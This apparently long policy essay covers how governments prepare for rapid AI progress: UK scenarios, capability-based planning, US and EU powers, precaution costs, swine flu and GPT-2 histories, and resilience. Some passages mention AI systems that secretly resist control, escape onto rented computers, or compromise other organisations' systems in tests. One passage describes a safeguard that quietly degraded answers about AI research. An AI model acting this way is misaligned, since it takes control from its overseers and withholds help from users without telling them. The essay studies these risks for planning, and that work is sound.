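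Spare hospital beds and protective equipment are useful in both an influenza and a coronavirus pandemic, so Mengesha and colleagues are too sweeping when they conclude that the influenza plan made the response to Covid-19 ineffective. When the disease is different from the one planned for, the parts of a plan that depend on how the disease spreads are the most likely to fail.

The government has since widened its pandemic planning to cover all five routes by which diseases spread. It now plans for "disease X", an unknown infection that could make half the population ill. The Cabinet Office is also reviewing the whole method so that officials can consider several scenarios for a risk, and changes are due from 2027. Considering several scenarios would be especially useful for AI, because officials who chose an AI-assisted cyber attack as their single worst case might prepare well for that and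 still have no plan for an AI system that copies itself onto rented computers.

### Five worlds for 2030

The UK already has several scenarios for AI. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026, updates a set from 2023. For the original set, officials chose five major uncertainties, such as how capable AI becomes and how far countries cooperate, and imagined two extremes for each, which gave 32 combinations. They removed the incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they thought most varied and informative. The new edition adds the effect on jobs as a sixth uncertainty and replaces one of the five scenarios.

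The table gives two of the six scores for each world. Both run from 1 to 5, and a higher security score means that AI is safer.

| World | What the best AI can do by 2030 | Capability | Security | Main trouble |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Slow Burn | Automates many digital tasks, but skilled people are better at open-ended work | 1 | 4 | AI adds little to growth, and fake media undermine trust |
| Open Frontier | The same | 1 | 2 | Freely available models help attackers, and some systems escape control |
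| Augmented Growth | Most tasks that a remote worker could do | 3 | 5 | Nobody can be sure that countries follow the agreed safety standards |
| Transformation Economy | The same | 3 | 4 | Unemployment reaches recession levels and profits go abroad |
| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all mental work | 5 | 1 | The leading system secretly resists control and runs critical services |

The officials did not estimate how likely any of the five scenarios is. They hope departments will use all five as a "shared baseline", by which they mean a common set of futures for testing policies. The scenarios are not a planning baseline, because they do not commit any department to being ready for any of them. The officials also say on the first page that the scenarios are not government policy.

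The scenarios are cautious about capability, as a safety plan should be. Even a capability score of 1 means AI substantially better than that of mid-2026, so no department can test its plans against them while assuming that progress stops. The dates are less cautious. In Take-Off, AI reaches extreme abilities from 2029 onwards, after automated AI research sets off rapid improvement. Less than five months after the scenarios came out, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research, based on the models it expected to build. This does not mean that a takeoff has begun, but a department that treated Take-Off as its worst case would be planning for a very severe outcome and might still overestimate how long it had to prepare.

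### Has any spending followed?

The UK has announced a lot of spending on AI risks since June, but ministers have not linked it to the scenarios. In September, the AI minister, Narayan, told Parliament that two programmes would receive £115 million in total, one on AI and biological threats and one to help the government respond to incidents involving AI agents (*Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). Narayan attributed the government's concern to rapid progress and to that summer's incidents, in which agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's own AI Security Institute did things their operators had not intended.

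The October Budget included more. The main security items in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) are:

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---:|
| A laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats, plus disease surveillance and treatments | £165 million |
| Extra money for the AI Security Institute | £120 million |
| A centre that uses AI to find weaknesses in important computer systems | £70 million |
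| A national cyber defence programme that uses AI agents | £60 million |

These add up to £415 million, though some of the money may overlap with the £115 million from September. The Budget also provides £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs and how the country should prepare.

The scenarios may have influenced these decisions without appearing in the announcements, since officials had used the earlier set to test policies. But the spending fits recent events at least as well as it fits the five scenarios. Most of it would help if criminals or hostile states used AI to attack computers or spread disease. Far less is meant for the mass unemployment in the Transformation Economy scenario, although welfare and training budgets could pay for part of the response.

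Judging by what the government pays for, the UK's planning baseline seems to be strong AI that sometimes misbehaves but that people can still control with good security. This fits Narayan's statement that existing best practice would almost certainly have prevented the summer's incidents. But Narayan also told Parliament that the affected organisations had met their own countries' cyber security standards, so ordinary compliance had not been enough.

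The UK government has begun to consider a worse case, an incident involving AI agents. The Cabinet Office's October press release *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warns that such an incident could unfold "quicker and wider" than the emergencies governments usually handle. Ministers are considering whether a cyber security bill should cover loss of control, and officials are working out how to respond to such an incident.

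Ministers have gone further than the risk register in how they talk about AI. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech given the same day, Narayan (2026) speaks of crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence". In *Prepare or decline*, Liz Kendall (2026), technology secretary that spring, complains that AI has not so far been a top priority for the government and wants AI to shape the next round of spending decisions.

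### Planning for what the state must be able to do

Defence planners prepare for events even when they disagree about how likely those events are. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gives the example of a crisis over Taiwan, which deserves a full plan even if people think it unlikely. RAND adds that planning for a hard case often produces tools that also work in easier ones.

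*Capability-based planning* does this for many possible events at once. Planners imagine a wide range of emergencies and ask what the state would need to be able to do in each. They then look for abilities that are useful in many of the emergencies or indispensable in the worst. The method applies the same idea as robust decision making.

If an unreleased model copied itself onto rented computers, somebody would have to notice, one agency would have to take charge, and officials would need the legal power to make the owner of the computers shut them down. Planners can check whether the state has these abilities without knowing how likely a model is to escape.

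The choice of scenarios can still distort the result. In the 2000s, American officials derived a national list of capabilities from 15 scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism. As Mengesha and colleagues point out, this tilted the list towards terrorism, and the scenarios kept shaping it long after the threats had changed.

Mengesha and colleagues tried the method on AI in a small pilot published in August 2026. They collected 28 scenarios of four kinds: people losing control of AI, somebody using AI to seize power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyber attacks. They chose three yes-or-no features for each kind, such as whether somebody intended the harm, and looked for scenarios with different combinations of these features. They also listed 65 capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as containing AI systems already in use.

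For each scenario and capability, the raters asked three questions:

- Does the capability meet a need in this scenario?
- Could a competent government improvise it in time?
- Would the response fail without it?

They then scored how much the capability would help and how much harm it might do to others, each on a three-point scale. The team had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities, and no more than two people rated each one. The pilot covered 364 of the 1,820 possible combinations of scenario and capability.

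The team rated 12 of the 13 capabilities as ones governments would usually have to prepare in advance rather than improvise. Existing institutions could handle parts of a biological or cyber attack but were much less ready for a loss of control or a seizure of power.

The team also compared several rules for choosing which capabilities to build first. One favours those that help in many scenarios without doing much harm, while another counts only those that are indispensable in the worst scenarios. Getting institutions to work together and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. If that result holds, a government could start on both before deciding how much risk to accept. The exception was a rule that counts only capabilities able to change the course of a crisis. Under it, mobilising institutions qualified in just 4% of scenarios, and containing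 AI systems already in use qualified in 32%.

In some loss-of-control scenarios, the team judged 12 of the 13 capabilities to be indispensable. A response that needs all 12 is fragile. If each has a 95% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that they all work is only 54%. A government that builds 11 of them may have spent a great deal and still be unable to respond. This finding depends on the judgement that nothing could replace a missing capability, but in a real crisis officials might find a clumsy substitute.

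Mengesha and colleagues present the results as an illustration and do not hold them strongly. They made the ratings themselves instead of asking a panel of experts, and where no state has ever acted, the ratings are informed guesses. Even with every scenario weighted equally, the ranking depends on which scenarios are included, so adding five more cyber attacks would raise the rank of cyber defences. The method also does not show how much to spend on each capability or when to start building it.

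The pilot uses the term "no-regret" for capabilities that help in many scenarios, but a *no-regret measure* is a preparation worth its cost whether or not the feared future arrives. The pilot can't show which capabilities meet that definition, because every scenario is a crisis and the ratings leave out the cost of building a capability. Two of the team's recommendations probably meet it because they are cheap: choosing a lead agency now for each kind of AI crisis, and checking which contacts at AI companies and allied governments would take part in a response.

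### What are the United States and the European Union ready for?

The powers a government gives itself are also clues to its planning case, but they can mislead because laws result from political bargains and some plans are secret.

In June 2026, an American executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the best AI models up to 30 days before release. The order rules out mandatory licensing. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that companies now need government permission in practice. In October, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence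 Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner reported that month.

Judging by these measures, officials seem to plan for a case in which one very capable model is about to reach the public or a foreign rival and they have to stop it quickly. The government has shown that it can act this way. It seems less ready for danger that begins inside a company. OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face's systems during a test, and a check in the last 30 days before release might come too late for such an incident. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials also monitor earlier stages.

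The European Union relies more on formal rules. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their developers. The Next Web reported that month that the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) requires companies that sign its safety chapter to estimate when they will first build a model in a higher risk tier than any they already have. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities. This is a sensible way to get early warning, because developers know the most about their unreleased models, but they also have reasons to name a late date.

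The EU appears to plan for AI that becomes more dangerous in steps its developers can foresee, slowly enough for regulators to ask questions and impose penalties. This too is an inference, and the response to the summer's incidents gives it some support. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their testing. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers think the law doesn't cover such tests because it exempts research. Even if they are wrong and the Commission can punish carelessness, an investigation that starts months after an incident cannot contain an agent that is still at large.

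Europe and some American states also require companies to report serious incidents. Mengesha and colleagues object that these laws assume somebody in government can work out what happened, contain it and repair the damage. Officials can test this assumption before a real report arrives. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members facing a simulated AI crisis.

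## What does it cost to prepare for a success that does not come?

Running a simulated crisis takes a few officials some time. Other preparations, such as restrictions on what AI companies may release, can be expensive if the danger arrives decades late or not at all.

The argument for accepting that expense is that preparing too late could do more harm than preparing too early. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes both outcomes. If AI transforms the world in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, dangerous abilities may come into use without safeguards while regulators improvise. If it arrives in 2050 instead, an early start will have left the government with technical experts and ways of testing AI, which are useful anyway.

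The losses from precaution are easy to overlook. People can see a disaster and blame somebody for not preparing. The losses from excessive caution come later and fall on many people, and some leave no trace, since nobody can count the inventions that researchers never tried to make. RAND adds that the argument from asymmetry can justify almost any level of spending. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and has a 1% chance of happening. A project that removes a thousandth of that risk is then worth $100 million. Nobody could measure so small an effect, so anyone who wants $100 million can claim that their project would achieve it. This problem differs from Pascal's mugging because the 1% chance of catastrophe is not tiny, and the doubt is about how much the project would reduce the risk.

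RAND still thinks security policies should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared would be far worse than building testing facilities too early. This reasoning is convincing for testing facilities, which are fairly cheap, but it does not follow that every security measure is worth taking early.

### Who pays for precaution?

Most obviously, preparation takes money and skilled work, and it can delay the project. OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026, for example, delayed its largest training run. Preparation also displaces other research, which is harder to notice. Someone who spends a year testing for a hypothetical ability cannot spend that year studying fraud that is already happening. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, criticizes safety research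 for concentrating on the harm AI could do, while surprisingly little is known about how criminals and other attackers use it.

Rules can also favour large firms. Suppose every new model needs $5 million of tests and paperwork before release. That adds 0.5% to the cost of a model that took $1 billion to train, but 50% to the cost of a $10 million one. Small developers may give up, leaving a few companies in control of the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about this because they expect many of the dangers to come from people using AI to gain power or money, and concentration makes those dangers worse. Legislators can exempt small models, but an exempted model might turn out to be dangerous.

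This preparation also leaves people without useful products. Kapoor and Narayanan's later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute describes how the US government tried to keep strong encryption away from criminals. It restricted exports, proposed that software include a way in for the authorities, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. If the government had succeeded, few people would have known they were missing these services.

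A developer can make this loss visible by telling users when a safeguard affects them. When Anthropic released its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models in June 2026, one safeguard gave people worse answers about AI research without telling them, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI. After sharp criticism, Anthropic changed the safeguard so that the model either refuses such requests or passes them to a weaker model, and tells the user. People still lose some help, but they can look for it elsewhere and complain if the refusals seem unreasonable.

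Forecasts of sudden success may help bring it about. In the 1960s Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling regularly. Chipmakers came to base their plans on this trend. RAND quotes Moore as saying that the trend had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it did not keep up.

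Warnings about AI could work the same way, because investors and rival governments who hear that AI will soon be immensely powerful will also infer that it will be immensely valuable. Suppose a forecast attracts enough safety funding for researchers to finish their work six months sooner, but also enough investment for the dangerous system to arrive nine months sooner. The researchers are then three months worse off than without the forecast. Nobody has measured either effect. A forecast that AI is far away can also do harm by making people complacent, and forecasters who keep quiet leave governments and safety researchers without a shared date to plan around.

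Finally, a false alarm can damage the credibility of the people who raised it. Swine flu in 1976 and the language model GPT-2 in 2019 are two cases in which people prepared for a danger that did not come when they expected it.

### Swine flu in 1976

In February 1976 a soldier died of influenza at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Laboratories identified a swine flu virus that seemed related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and tests suggested that more than 200 soldiers had caught it. In March President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. Vaccination began on 1 October. No pandemic came, but by the time officials suspended the programme on 16 December, about 45 million people, roughly a fifth of the population, had received the vaccine.

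Officials stopped because some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. Most patients recover, but some die. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) puts the added risk at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, which would mean about 450 extra cases. Earlier trials were very unlikely to reveal this, since a trial with 5,000 volunteers would have had about a 5% chance of finding even one extra case.

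The officials had some reason to err on the side of vaccination, even though the programme looks foolish in hindsight. Suppose a pandemic would have killed one in 1,000 of those 45 million people, and the vaccine would have saved 70% of them, or 31,500 lives. If 5% of the extra Guillain-Barré cases were fatal, the vaccine killed about 22 people. Counting only deaths, vaccination was worthwhile if the chance of a pandemic was above about 0.07%.

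However, officials could have prepared without vaccinating everyone at once. Manufacturers had to start early because the vaccine took months to make, but officials could have stored it and waited to see whether the virus appeared somewhere else. Albert Sabin, who had developed a polio vaccine, came to favour this. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), a study commissioned by the government, Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg criticise officials for deciding more in March than they needed to, and for making no proper plan to reconsider.

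Waiting would also have been risky, because influenza can cross a country in weeks and vaccinating everyone takes months. Even if a stockpile would have saved half as many lives as immediate vaccination, it was the worse choice at any chance of an outbreak above about 0.14%. By October, the southern hemisphere's winter had passed without an outbreak, which should have made officials much less worried. It is hard to say whether the chance had fallen below 0.14%. But the calculation leaves out paralysis and the loss of public trust, which both strengthen the case for a stockpile. The director of the CDC lost his job a few months later.

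### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write convincing fake news. It released only a small version at first because it was worried about misuse. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that some researchers thought this was wise and others dismissed it as a publicity stunt. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model of 1.5 billion parameters in November 2019.

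OpenAI and its partners used the delay to study the danger. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* (2019) reports that 72% of one group of readers found articles by GPT-2 credible, compared with 83% for real articles from The New York Times. In OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* (2019), three versions of the model are compared on a ten-point scale of credibility:

| Parameters | Credibility score |
|---|---:|
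| 355 million | 6.07 |
| 774 million | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The last step made little difference, so OpenAI was more willing to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full GPT-2 model's writing, but warned that this was too inaccurate to use alone. False alarms could outnumber correct ones, as with ChatGPT's checks for rare signs of distress. If GPT-2 wrote 100 of 10,000 articles and the detector wrongly flagged 5% of the others, about five in six flags would be wrong.

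The delay probably did little to prevent misuse. By August more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, so a determined propagandist might have done the same. But the delay also did little harm, since most people only had to wait nine months for a model that wrote passable text. Oren Etzioni, whose institute also released a model in stages, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, answered such doubts by saying that AI researchers would one day need examples of how to handle high-stakes work, and would have to create them if none existed.

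Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, has since become more critical of the episode. In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) describes "wild-eyed technologists" making very confident claims about the future. According to a passage quoted in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024), people who understand a technology may correctly foresee its dangers but judge poorly when they will come, how widespread they will be and how much harm they will do. By 2024, anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20.

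The decision looks more useful as practice for a later case than as a warning. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations, which used it to find and fix weaknesses in their software. This time the developer had much stronger evidence. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks in a test based on flaws in the Firefox browser, while an earlier model produced two in several hundred attempts. It also found a way to crash computers running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, through a flaw that had been missed for 27 years.

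Some critics still saw a publicity stunt, particularly after Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public two months later (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, accuses the company of manipulating the media and points out that OpenAI had said much the same about GPT-2. The quick release is weak evidence of a bluff, because Anthropic had said from the start that it would release such models once it had suitable safeguards. But critics could easily compare the warning to the one about GPT-2, and people who remember a false alarm may ignore a later warning with better evidence.

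### Is resilience a better way to prepare?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI will transform society and that its abilities will keep improving quickly. But they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast the effects arrive. Even if AI designs promising drugs much faster, for example, patients will still have to wait years for clinical trials. They want researchers to ask how trials could become faster without becoming less safe, rather than treat the delay as a reason to relax.

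They also want *resilience*, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, to become central to how society handles AI risk. They call it the most neglected defence. They criticise both AI company leaders who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle and opponents of those companies who rely mainly on slowing AI down.

The best example in the essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute is past computer security. Early internet worms caused billions of dollars of damage, but governments did not respond by restricting access to computers. Instead, companies paid people to report flaws, tested software automatically and distributed fixes faster. The essay notes that some freely available programs had been better than people at finding flaws for years, and that defenders made good use of them. It suggests that governments neglect resilience partly because it requires many agencies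 to cooperate and legislators to provide money, whereas a president can restrict a few companies by decree.

Kapoor and Narayanan accept that slow adoption by institutions offers little protection against misuse. A hospital may take years to adopt an AI system, but a criminal can use one to attack the hospital immediately. This strengthens their case for resilience, since the hospital needs better defences whichever model the criminal uses.

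Resilience is less reassuring if AI starts improving itself very quickly. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that AI can yet do open-ended research, because expert reviewers clearly rejected papers that AI agents had written in their tests. They published this on 10 November, the day Anthropic disclosed that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. AI could speed up research inside a company and still write papers that reviewers reject, since much of AI research consists of programming and experiments that computers can check. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and then to overcome the limits on which such critics base their arguments. If so, well-defended hospitals would still be useful but not sufficient.

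In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, philosopher William MacAskill and researcher Fin Moorhouse say they think such a burst of progress is more likely than not this century. If they are wrong, they argue, little will be lost on much of the preparation, such as if-then commitments. They compare preparation to home insurance, which nobody can buy once the house is on fire.

The insurance comparison is a good one, but it also shows why the price matters. If a $300,000 house has a one in 1,000 chance of burning down each year, the expected loss is $300. An owner might sensibly pay $500 for insurance, but not $30,000. Some of MacAskill and Moorhouse's proposals are cheap, such as training civil servants to use advanced AI, but others are expensive, such as using regulation to slow the fastest period of progress. They acknowledge that without international agreement, slowing down could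 simply give an advantage to countries that refuse to join. They also accept that some early work would be wasted even if they are right, because AI that speeds up drug discovery would soon overtake people who had searched for drugs by hand.

Measures that build resilience can also increase risk. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend encouraging competition and freely available models, but admit that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They would proceed cautiously and be ready to change course.

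### Which measures need strong evidence?

Whether a measure is worth taking early depends on what it costs if the feared success never comes, and on how much would be lost by waiting. Let C be the cost of taking the measure unnecessarily. Let B be the harm it would prevent, after subtracting its cost and whatever harm a cheaper measure or a later start would have prevented anyway. By the newsvendor's reasoning, the measure is worth taking now if the chance of sudden success is above

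C / (B + C).

RAND objects that the argument can justify anything. Subtracting what cheaper measures would achieve from each new safeguard's benefit helps answer this objection, because a planner can no longer credit each one with preventing the whole catastrophe.

Suppose releasing a model in stages costs 1 unit and, if AI succeeds suddenly, prevents enough harm to give a net benefit of 49 units. It is worth doing if the chance of sudden success is above 2%. Suppose a ban on publishing powerful models costs 30 units and, because the staged release already provides some protection, adds a net benefit of only 20. The ban is worth it only if the chance is above 60%. But if AI would advance too fast for anyone to introduce the ban later, its net benefit might be 270, and a chance above 10% would be enough. Evidence for an expensive measure therefore has to address how fast AI may advance as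 well as what abilities it may reach.

The table sorts six measures on this basis.

| Measure | Type | If sudden success never comes | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix software flaws in hospitals and power grids | No-regret | Ordinary criminals find it harder to break in | None |
| Train civil servants to use and test AI | No-regret | Government makes better use of ordinary AI | None |
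| Release a model in stages | Reversible | Users wait a few months | A few percent chance of a serious danger that tests have not ruled out |
| Pause a training run for a few weeks | Reversible | The developer loses time and money | The same, plus a reason to think that the danger could arise during training |
| Ban the publication of powerful models | Costly if wrong | Fewer competitors and less independent research | A demonstrated danger, confirmed by outsiders, that milder measures cannot contain in time |
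| Combine the leading AI projects into one | Costly if wrong | A few people hold power that others may be unable to take back | All of that, plus strong evidence that takeoff is close and that competition would make it unsafe |

The first two measures need only be good value, but officials still have to check that they are. A poor training course wastes money even if it is presented as "AI preparedness". The two reversible measures require little evidence because the developer can end them when better evidence arrives. They should require more if a pause lasts for months or rivals take advantage of it.

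The justification a measure needs should also depend on how the measure works. Kapoor and Narayanan argue in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that a government needs a stronger justification if it acts before any harm has occurred, restricts people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses ordinary lawmaking. A government that bans publication by emergency order could be doing all three.

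Some expensive measures take too long to introduce once the evidence is strong. Experience with the swine flu programme suggests preparing such measures in advance and deciding separately whether to proceed. Legislators could write a ban now, settle who would enforce it, and require a further vote before it takes effect. RAND warns against making such responses automatic, because AI has already passed many remarkable milestones without any obvious change in policy, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully predict. A trigger could instead require legislators to meet and decide within a week.

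They should also plan how to end a restriction. Clark, quoted by Willison, warns that "policy is a ratchet" because governments rarely give up power. They sometimes do, as with the American encryption rules, but only after long resistance. Clark, quoted in *GPT2, Five Years On*, also recommends a few ideas that are "robustly good in all futures" over confident bets on one future. A government that must make such a bet can give the law an expiry date, so that anyone who wants to keep the restriction must show that it is still needed.
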